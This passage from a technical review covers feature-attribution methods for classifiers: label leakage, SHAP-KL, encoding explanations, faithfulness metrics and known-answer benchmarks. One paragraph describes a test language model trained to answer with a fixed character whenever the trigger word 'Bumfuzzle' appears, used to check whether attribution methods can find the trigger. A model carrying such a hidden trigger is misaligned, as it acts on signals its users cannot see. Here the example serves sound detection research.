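In their example, a hospital discharge note says the patient "denies chest pain". A model given the whole note might predict a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation of "readmitted" would leave out "denies", which could make the chance appear to be 80%. These figures are hypothetical, but the same thing happens in the three-class example. At (1, 1), x2 has a negative SHAP score for A's probability. If we show only the top feature, x1, and leave x2 at its baseline, A's probability rises from 0.721 to 0.844.

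### The true label and the predicted label

Researchers with labelled data can choose to explain the true label, but a doctor with a new patient doesn't know it and would normally explain the predicted class. Jethani and colleagues prove three lemmas about these two cases, comparing the probability of a label given the whole input with its probability given only the features shown.

**Explaining the true label can leak it (Lemma 1).** When a method explains the true label, the top features can predict that label better, on average, than the whole input does. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage, because the extra information comes from the label that the method was given. In their proof, x1 is a number between 0 and 1, the second feature is constant, and the probability of label 1 is x1/2 + 1/4. The explanation shows x1 if x1 favours the true label, and otherwise shows the constant.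 If x1 is 0.2, label 1 has a probability of 35%. When the true label is 1, the reader sees only the constant and would give label 1 a probability of 50%. When the true label is 0, the reader sees x1 and correctly gives label 0 a probability of 65%. The true label therefore never looks less likely than it is, and sometimes looks more likely.

By Lemma 2, a method that doesn't use the true label can't leak it on average, because it works only from the input, and processing an input can't add information about the label. This also covers methods that explain the predicted class, since the prediction depends only on the input.

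**Lemma 3 shows that explaining the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for some inputs.** The proof uses two yes/no features and three classes. Class 1 has a probability of 1 if x1 is on and x2 is off, and 0.5 otherwise, so the model always predicts it. x1 is on in 80% of cases and x2 in half of them. The explanation shows x1 when x1 is on, and x2 when x2 is off. The correct probability is 0.5 when both features are on and when both are off. If both are on, the reader sees only that x1 is on, which suggests a probability of 0.75. If both are off, the reader sees only that x2 is off, which suggests 0.9.

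Lemma 3 is a weak result because almost any explanation that hides a relevant feature makes the predicted class look too likely for some inputs and too unlikely for others. In the same example, always showing x1 would also suggest 0.75 when both features are on, and 0.75 instead of 1 when only x1 is on. The lemma doesn't establish that explanations of the predicted class make that class look too likely on average.

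### SHAP-KL scores the whole set of probabilities

Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods as an alternative. These give each input one set of scores, based on how much all the class probabilities change when features are missing. SHAP-KL measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same. SHAP-KL uses the ordinary Shapley formula, with the value of a set of features S defined as

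v(S) = −KL( prediction from all features ‖ prediction from S )

A feature therefore scores well if adding it brings the prediction closer to the final one. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) had already suggested using the KL divergence in SHAP for problems with several classes.

For the input (1, 1) in the three-class example, the divergences are:

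| Features present | P(A), P(B), P(C) | Divergence from the full prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.454 |
| x1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.095 |
| x2 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 0.511 |
| Both | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | 0 |

Adding x1 first reduces the divergence by 0.358, and adding it after x2 reduces it by 0.511, so x1 scores the average, about 0.43. Adding x2 first increases the divergence by 0.057, because the prediction moves towards B, while adding it after x1 reduces the divergence by 0.095, so x2 scores about 0.02. The two scores add up to 0.454, the divergence between the baseline and the full prediction. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) proves that KL-based scores always add up in this way.

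Neither score has a sign for any class, so the scores don't show that x1 favours A or that x2 favours B. The score of 0.02 also makes x2 look unimportant, although x2 lowers A's probability by 12 percentage points when x1 is on. A feature's SHAP-KL score is the average of its Shapley values on the classes' log-probabilities, weighted by each class's final probability. The score for x2 is small because the contributions from A (−0.168), B (0.204) and C (−0.016) nearly cancel.

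The weights have an advantage over centred logits, because a class that the model practically never predicts has almost no influence on the scores. But if the model is nearly certain of one class, that class gets almost all the weight. SHAP-KL then gives nearly the same scores as an ordinary SHAP explanation of the class's log-probability, so the two can differ substantially only when the model is unsure.

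Even then, SHAP-KL doesn't always prevent exaggeration. It ranks x1 first in the three-class example, so showing only x1 also raises the probability of A to 0.844.

SHAP-KL can help with the discharge note. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of readmission when the note contains neither "denies" nor "chest pain", 80% with only "chest pain", 50% with only "denies", and 55% with both. SHAP gives "chest pain" a score of 0.175 and "denies" −0.125, while SHAP-KL gives them −0.074 and 0.079. SHAP-KL therefore ranks "denies" first, and the model's prediction from that word alone (50%) is much closer to its prediction from both (55%) than its prediction from "chest pain" alone (80%). However, a clinician who saw only "denies" wouldn't know what the patient had denied.

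### Testing explanations on masked inputs

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on three kinds of medical data:

- **Heart traces.** The model looks for right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, in ten-second recordings. About 8% of the recordings show it.
- **Retinal images.** The model assigns one of five grades, from no diabetic eye disease to the most advanced form.
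- **Discharge notes.** The model predicts whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

Seven of the methods are class-dependent: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP-S and FastSHAP. SHAP-S fills in missing features with a trained model instead of a baseline, and FastSHAP trains a network to produce Shapley values in one step. The other three are distribution-aware: SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X. FastSHAP-KL is a fast version of SHAP-KL, and REAL-X trains a network to choose a small set of features that preserves the prediction.

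To avoid the unnatural inputs of an ordinary deletion test, the researchers trained a second model, called a surrogate, on inputs with random parts masked. The masked parts were squares of an image, 0.08-second stretches of a heart trace or pieces of text. On complete inputs, the surrogate performed about as well as the original model. The researchers used the same surrogate for every method on a data set, so it couldn't adapt to the features that a particular method tends to select.

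The researchers then gave the surrogate the top n% of each input's features, for 13 values of n from 0 to 100. An inclusion curve plots the average log probability that the surrogate assigned to the true label at each n. The area under the curve summarises the results for all values of n, and an area closer to zero is better.

#### Results with the true label

When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many of their curves rose above the level for the complete input on all three data sets, which means the top features predicted the label better than the complete input did, as Lemma 1 allows. But a surrogate that was more accurate on partly masked inputs would have the same effect.

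Lemma 2 helps estimate how much of the excess comes from such errors, because distribution-aware methods shouldn't beat the complete input. FastSHAP-KL beat it slightly on the retinal images, and so did SHAP-KL on the discharge notes. The class-dependent methods beat it by more, so Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because each method gives the surrogate different parts of the input, and the surrogate's errors may depend on which parts it receives.

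They also compared SHAP-KL with SHAP-S on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Only SHAP-S rose above the level for the complete input.

#### Results with the predicted class

In practice, explanations of the predicted class matter more. The areas under the inclusion curves were:

| Method | Heart traces | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
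| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

(REAL-X failed to train on the discharge notes, and Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks.)

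The fairest comparisons are SHAP-KL with SHAP-S and FastSHAP-KL with FastSHAP, because the methods in each pair differ mainly in whether they explain one class or all of them. The KL versions did better on the heart traces and retinal images, though SHAP-KL's lead on the retinal images was within the margin of error. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461.

On the discharge notes, LIME and SHAP-S did best, and both KL versions did slightly worse than their counterparts. The differences are small, with all eight methods scoring between −0.614 and −0.635. Always giving the two outcomes equal probabilities would score −0.69.

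Other differences between the methods matter too. Grad-CAM almost matched REAL-X on the heart traces, although it is class-dependent. On the retinal images, Integrated Gradients came second and REAL-X came second to last.

The retinal scores are surprisingly low. Only FastSHAP-KL and Integrated Gradients scored clearly above −1.61, the score from giving all five grades equal probabilities. One possible reason is that the researchers tested on equal numbers of images from each grade, while 73.5% of the full data set was normal. A surrogate that had learned the original proportions would score about −2.5 on a fully masked image. Such a mismatch would also make Lemma 2 less reliable as a gauge, because the lemma assumes that the probabilities are right for the test data.

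Jethani and colleagues prove that, among methods without access to the true label, the best possible one by this measure is distribution-aware. This follows from the choice of measure, which gives better scores to features that let the surrogate recover the probabilities of all the classes. The area under the curve also doesn't show directly whether the predicted class looked too likely. That would require comparing the probability of the predicted class given the top features with its probability given the complete input, and the experiment's reported results don't include this comparison.

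Inclusion curves have another limitation, which Jethani and colleagues illustrate with three features. Suppose x3 alone predicts the label almost perfectly, while x1 and x2 predict it perfectly together but poorly on their own. The best single feature is x3, and the best pair is x1 and x2. No ranking can produce both, because the top two features in a ranking include the top one.

### When to explain a single class

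Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over explaining the true label. For the predicted class, they leave the choice open and suggest drawing inclusion curves for the model in question. Class-specific scores are still useful when someone wants to know what raises or lowers the probability of one fixed class for every input. For example, a chemist looking for an antibiotic wants to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop a bacterium from growing. How best to evaluate such explanations is still an open question.

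*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that Shapley values computed from different quantities measure different things. SHAP-KL shows which features recover the prediction, but the chemist needs SHAP, which shows the features that raise the probability of a class.

Jethani and colleagues say that someone who uses a class-dependent method to understand a whole prediction should read the explanations for every class. They doubt that this is realistic. With 289 squares and five possible grades, each retinal image has 1,445 scores. They suggest studying how miscalibrated explanations affect people's decisions, but their own experiment involved no human readers.

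A simpler remedy for part of the problem is to rank features by the absolute size of their scores and show the signs. The inclusion curves rank features by their signed scores, so the strongest evidence against a class comes last. A chart ranked by absolute size would give "denies" the second-longest bar, pointing down, and the reader would see the evidence against readmission without looking at a second class. This doesn't help with Grad-CAM, which removes negative values from its heat maps. It also doesn't show which rival class gains. For that, the reader needs a contrastive method or the flip probabilities of Franceschi and colleagues.

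*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) raises the related concern that explaining a prediction at all can give false confidence when the model is very uncertain. Showing the probability next to the explanation would at least let the clinician see that the model's estimate was 55%.

### Information hidden in the choice of features

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment. Follow-up work has mostly studied the wider problem that the choice of features can itself carry information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, had shown that a network trained to select features can learn to encode its prediction in the selection.

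Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine a classifier that tells pneumonia from a cold, and an explanation that shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature helps to predict pneumonia, but anyone who knew the rule could infer the diagnosis from which one was shown. Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if knowing which features it selected helps to predict the label, even for someone who already knows the values of those features. Unlike label leakage, encoding doesn't require access to the true label.

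The example for Lemma 3 contains a case of encoding. When both features are off, the explanation shows only x2, and the reader estimates 0.9. A reader who knew that the explanation shows x2 only when x1 is off would correctly estimate 0.5.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selection is free of leakage only if it doesn't depend on the label or on the values of the features it hides. Their definition of label leakage is broader than that of Jethani and colleagues because it also covers methods that never see the label. By this standard, the top features of SHAP and SHAP-KL can leak, since both methods use the whole input to decide what to show. Oosterhuis and colleagues' method avoids this by revealing features in rounds, using only the values already revealed to choose each new one.

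Puli and colleagues also give reason to doubt the surrogate's score as a measure of explanations. They prove that an encoding explanation can't achieve the best possible score, but that it can beat a non-encoding one when both are limited to a few features. They tested this with images divided into four patches, where a colour determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. An encoding explanation, which used the colour to choose the right animal but showed only the animal, scored −0.41. A non-encoding explanation that always showed the same animal patch scored −0.61. REAL-X, limited to one patch, chose the same patch as the encoding explanation for every image.

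People can exploit this weakness deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews in which the words were chosen to signal the predicted label. With only ten words per review, the surrogate's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough that the explanations were not detected as encoding the label.

Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding from the surrogate's score. With the penalty, the explanation that hid the colour fell to −0.87, below the −0.61 of the explanation that did not hide it. They also say that in the retinal experiment, errors in the surrogate made small sets of features score higher than the full input.

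Researchers still disagree about whether REAL-X leaks information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) lists it as free of leakage, despite the result with the animal pictures. The disagreement seems to be partly about definitions. *Hide&Seek* mainly addresses the case where a selector and a predictor train together and learn to use the pattern of blanks as a code. REAL-X prevents this by training its predictor first, on random masks, but it can still choose what to show based on a feature that it hides.

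## Tests of whether attributions match what the model computes

An explanation that leaks nothing about the label can still be wrong about the model. To check it, we first have to decide whether it is meant to describe the model's behaviour (the output for each input) or the internal computation that produces that output. SHAP and LIME normally use only the behaviour. They run the model on altered inputs and record the outputs, so two models with the same outputs get the same scores, even if their internal computations differ.

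Two small networks can compute the same logit of A in different ways. The first has one internal unit for 3x1 and one for x2, and adds them. The second has one unit for x1 − x2 and one for x2, and computes 3(x1 − x2) + 4x2, which equals 3x1 + x2 for every input. SHAP therefore gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of 1 at (1, 1) in both networks, even though the difference unit in the second network is 0 at this input and the whole logit of 4 comes from the other unit.

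Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom called implementation invariance, the same requirement as the model invariance described earlier. The axiom suits explanations of a model's behaviour. SHAP's tree explainer can violate it when the explainer follows the trees' branches, because two trees that compute the same function can apply their tests in a different order and so get different attributions.

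Two networks that make identical predictions can get different scores if their baselines don't represent the same input. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that recognise handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. The predictions were identical, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. With a black baseline for both networks, the maps agreed. Similarly, if we recode x1 in the three-class example as −1 for off and 0 for on, and keep a baseline of zero, the score of x1 for A at the input originally coded (1, 1) drops from 3 to 0.

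Two models can be equally accurate and still give different outputs for the same input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can also get contradictory attributions for the same input. These researchers work for Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models and so has an interest in showing the weaknesses of post-hoc methods.

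### Three formulas for faithfulness

The deletion test can remove features in steps, from the highest-scored down, and average the fall in the output. An insertion test starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred photograph, and restores the highest-scored features first. If the attributions match what the model computes, the output should rise quickly.

Shanklin and colleagues compare three related measures. Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in 2019, and DeYoung and colleagues introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2020. Write s(x) for the model's output for the predicted class, φ for the list of attributions and R for the set of features that an explanation selects. Then:

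- Infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ], where I is a random change subtracted from the input. The attributions predict how far the output will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). Higher is better.

We can calculate all three for the probability of A at (1, 1). The SHAP scores predict that removing x1 will lower the probability by 0.494 and that removing x2 will raise it by 0.106. It actually falls by 0.477 and rises by 0.122. Both predictions are off by 0.017, so the infidelity is about 0.0003 if the perturbation I removes one feature at a time. If the explanation selects only x1, its comprehensiveness is 0.477 and its sufficiency is −0.122.

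The negative sufficiency shows a problem with the measure. Keeping only x1 gives A a higher probability than the full input does, yet this scores better than reproducing the probability exactly.

Infidelity depends on which changes to the input we test. In the earlier model that multiplies its two inputs, SHAP gives each feature 0.5 at (1, 1), while removing either one lowers the output by 1. If the perturbation I removes one feature at a time, a method that gives each feature 1 has an infidelity of 0, and SHAP has 0.25. If I removes both together, the output still falls by only 1, so SHAP has an infidelity of 0 and the other method has 1. Neither result shows that one method describes the model better, because each method exactly matches the output change in one of the two tests.

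### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

To prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four yes/no features, all on, and an output of 20. The numbers can be divided by 20 to give probabilities. Switching off the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of attributions and select the top two features from each:

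| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different set of attributions scores best on each measure. The first set exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 by themselves. This is because feature 1 has a large effect when the other features are on but very little when only feature 2 is on. The model isn't especially unusual, since switching on a feature never lowers its output.

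These tests check different things because attributions have no fixed interpretation. Infidelity tests whether the output falls by the amounts the attributions predict when the input is changed. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the selected features, and sufficiency tests whether those features alone are enough to produce it.

#### Reasons for refusing credit

The case study concerns the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in these notices. Their procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and reports the factors with the largest scores.

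Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, which is more than correcting either listed factor would remove. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason, from the notice, to check it.

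We can apply two of the formulas to this case, using log-odds instead of probabilities:

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, missed payments | 7 | 6.5 |

The notice that the bank's procedure would send scores better on sufficiency, but the other notice scores better on comprehensiveness and would probably be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

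Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied whenever at least one factor was bad. If both were bad, correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would get any credit. Shapley values would still give each factor 2.

The law requires accurate principal reasons, but the official guidance accepts more than one method for choosing them and doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find the choice of baseline clearer. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the baseline should be an applicant who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its worked example uses a much stronger applicant, with favourable 75th-percentile values.

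### Retraining after removal

All tests that remove features share the problem of unnatural inputs. Madsen and colleagues describe a condition called validity, which requires the model to have been trained on inputs like the altered ones. They train their own language model on text with hidden words, so hiding a word later gives it a familiar kind of input, but most deployed classifiers have had no such training.

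In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to get around this. For each attribution method, it works as follows:

1. Score the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

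If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. The fall can't be due to unfamiliar grey patches, because the new network was trained on them. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

ROAR tests a different network from the one the attributions are supposed to explain. Suppose x1 and x2 always have the same value in the training data, and the original classifier relies mainly on x1. A faithful method ranks x1 first. After ROAR removes x1, the new classifier learns the same thing from x2 and loses no accuracy, so ranking x1 first does not improve the method's score. The new network can also learn to predict the class from the pattern of removed pixels, as in the encoding problem that Puli and colleagues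 describe. ROAR is better suited to finding where a data set holds information that appears nowhere else. The surrogate used for Jethani and colleagues' inclusion curves avoids the repeated retraining, but it is also a substitute for the original model.

### Randomising the weights

Class-sensitivity tests change the class and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues changed the network instead. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the upper layers became random, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels.

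Testing whether a heat map changes when the network's weights are randomized was useful because many people had judged heat maps by eye. A map that stays the same after the network has lost what it learned can't be showing what it learned. But passing the test doesn't show that the attributions are correct. If we reversed the sign of every SHAP score, the scores would still change with the weights, so they would pass despite being wrong about every feature.

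In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of the failures came from the choice of task. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond to its outline. In 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the lower layers' influence intact, because channels with large activations still tend to contribute most to the output, so a good explanation should change only partly. They also showed that noisy, uninformative maps can score very well, because one noisy map doesn't resemble another.

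For softmax classifiers, sensitivity to the weights can be a fault in an attribution method. If new weights only add the same amount to every logit, the predicted probabilities don't change, so an explanation of the predictions shouldn't change either.

### Networks with a known answer

Another approach is to build a network whose workings are known and compare the attributions with the right answer. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, did this with small hand-built networks, each designed to show one kind of behaviour. They ran the attribution methods from Captum, a widely used software library. The errors below are mean squared differences from the expected attributions, except in the last column, where they are the mean squared attribution given to irrelevant features:

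| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Features shared by all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 62.9 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

All five methods were exact on the weighted sum. The last column is the most relevant to comparing classes. The network in that column ends in a softmax, and some features add the same amount to every logit. This doesn't change the probabilities, so those features should get no credit for the prediction. Most methods gave them none, because the attributions were computed for the probabilities.

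After seeing DeepLIFT's error of 62.9, Lee and colleagues found a mistake in the Captum software. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended subtracting the average over the classes when DeepLIFT explains logits, but Captum subtracted it only when explaining softmax outputs. The error on the raw logits was 0.991, and with the average subtracted, it was zero. The raw-logit error measures the shared amount described in the section on shift invariance.

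#### The answer depends on a rule for dividing credit

The other columns need more care. Suppose a feature x has a weight of 1 when a switch c is off and 3 when it is on. When x and c are both 1, the output is 3. Lee and colleagues define the right answer by removing x first and c second, which gives x all 3 and c nothing. The Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for c, because they average over both orders. They are wrong by this benchmark, although they describe the same known network and add up to the same total.

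A similar choice affects the cancelling features. If x would add w to the output but c cancels it, the benchmark's correct values are +w for x and −w for c. Shapley values are +w/2 and −w/2, while gradient methods give zero for both in the hand-built network. The Shapley values' squared error should therefore be a quarter of the gradient methods' error, and the reported errors of 0.055 and 0.175 are roughly in that proportion.

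KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method, so its errors need a different explanation. A shortage of samples is a more likely cause than the one Lee and colleagues give, which is that KernelSHAP fits a linear model to non-linear behaviour. With enough samples, its regression gives exact Shapley values for any model, linear or not. A shortage of samples would also explain why KernelSHAP was exact on the weighted sum, where a small sample is enough.

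Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The errors were usually larger, but a trained network may not have learned the intended formula, so some of the error may come from the network rather than the attribution method. The researchers acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not apply to real ones.

The same researchers also tested a language model trained to respond with one particular Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The score compares the attribution of that word with the positive attributions of all the other words. On the most strongly trained version, removing one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On a version with gentler training, no method scored above 0.08, although that model also responded to the trigger every time.

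#### Trained models

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use trained models and determine the correct attributions by altering the input. For images, they trained a network to classify silhouettes of artificial birds into 47 species. They measure the importance of a part, such as a wing or a beak, by removing it and recording how much the output changes. The method they build on includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so the altered images resemble images the network was trained on.

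They measured the overlap between each method's attributions and the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Bird silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

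RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the results. KernelSHAP scored very low on the time series, which trace the outlines of the birds, probably because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature.

On the silhouettes, a second measure reversed the ranking of the methods. It tests whether a method separates important areas from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 for chance. LIME scored 0.932, KernelSHAP 0.848 and Integrated Gradients 0.510. LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the image into patches, which kept the empty background separate from the bird. The benchmark also gives every pixel of a part the same importance, so a map that marks only the edge of a wing scores lower, even if the network uses that edge.

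The plain gradient scores almost perfectly on tabular data because of how the benchmark defines the right answer. Each feature has 101 possible values between 0 and 1, and its importance is the change in output when it moves down by one step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP instead explained how the output differs from its value at a baseline of zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method does best on every kind of data, but the scores in the table partly reflect which methods share the benchmark's definition of importance.

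#### Known answers for separate classes

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a three-class test with 20 features, of which only five matter. Each class has its own weights for those five features, and an example belongs to the class with the highest weighted sum after adding random noise. For each class, a feature's correct attribution is the absolute value of its weight times its distance from the average, rescaled so that the attributions sum to 1.

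Shift invariance makes this answer less certain. Adding the same numbers to all three classes' weights changes the attributions counted as correct but leaves every label unchanged, so a network trained only on the labels has no information about which version of the weights the researchers used. The differences between the classes' weights stay the same, so a contrastive version of the test would have a better-defined answer.

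Other benchmarks assume that an accurate model must use the intended features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the region that attributions should mark, because the models reach about 99% accuracy. That accuracy makes it likely that the models use the shape, but one corner might be enough to recognise a triangle, and a faithful map would then mark only the corner. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with backgrounds that gave no clue to the class. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network and about 70% for a vision transformer. The test can't show whether the remaining 30% is an error in the attributions or reflects the transformer's use of the background.

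### Changing the model's internal parts

Tests on inputs cannot distinguish the two small networks from the start of this section, because their outputs never differ, but changing their internal units can. At (1, 1), setting the unit for 3x1 to zero lowers the first network's logit from 4 to 1, while setting the second network's difference unit to zero changes nothing, because that unit is already zero. Claiming that a particular unit carries the effect of x1 is therefore stronger than claiming that the output depends on x1, and testing it requires changing the unit.

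Such interventions also have weaknesses. Removing a unit may have no effect because a second unit does the same job. Pushing a unit far beyond its usual range can produce states that never occur in normal use. Madsen and colleagues therefore require changes to internal variables to stay within the range seen in training. They also require the attribution to predict the effect of those changes.

#### Steering the features of a language model

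Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the effects of changes inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. Theirs had 32,768 features for layer 7.

Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a film review is positive or negative. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing each of 116 features, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

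The comparison uses rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Importance compares the absolute sizes of the scores and effects, and direction also takes their signs into account:

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

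SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features had large effects, but the signs of its values were almost no help in determining whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative. None of the three negative correlations was statistically significant. For the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, more strongly than they did with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right.

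The result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it appears. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed scores over 2,000 reviews, with a baseline of 100 other reviews from the same collection. A feature's average value should be nearly the same in both sets, so the sign of its average score depends largely on chance. For example, a feature with a weight of +2 that averages 0.50 in the reviews and 0.52 in the baseline would have an average score of −0.04, even though increasing it always makes the probe's output more positive. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they matched the direction of steering much better.

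Scores for single reviews preserved some information about the direction of the effects, but the relationship was weak. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a review, the correlation for direction was 0.144 with the linear probe and 0.094 with the neural one. For the averaged scores, the correlations were −0.311 and −0.438.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well, scoring 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.520, even though GPT-2's outputs moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

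A larger difficulty is that SHAP explained the probes, while the steering effects were measured on GPT-2's logits. A probe can find information in the activations that GPT-2 never uses, in which case the SHAP scores would be accurate for the probe but not for GPT-2. A more direct test would compute SHAP scores with the 116 features as inputs and the difference between the two logits as the output. The scores and the interventions would then both concern that difference, and any remaining mismatch would be harder to blame on the probe.

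## Studies of trained models, published uses and human readers

Suppose two analysts each train a classifier on the same data, run SHAP on the same person's prediction and get different charts. The charts may differ because SHAP drew different random samples, training produced a different model, or the analysts chose different types of model. Drawing more samples can fix only the first problem. In the other two cases, the analysts have different models, and each chart may correctly describe its own model.

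### Running SHAP twice on the same model

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effects of sampling and retraining separately. They tested five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, on four two-class data sets covering income, diabetes, credit risk and serious late payment of loans. To measure the effect of sampling, they kept the trained model fixed and explained its prediction for each person five times, with a new set of 100 reference rows each time. To measure the effect of retraining, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and trained the model with five different random seeds.

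For FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, they compared pairs of runs that explained the same prediction of the same trained model:

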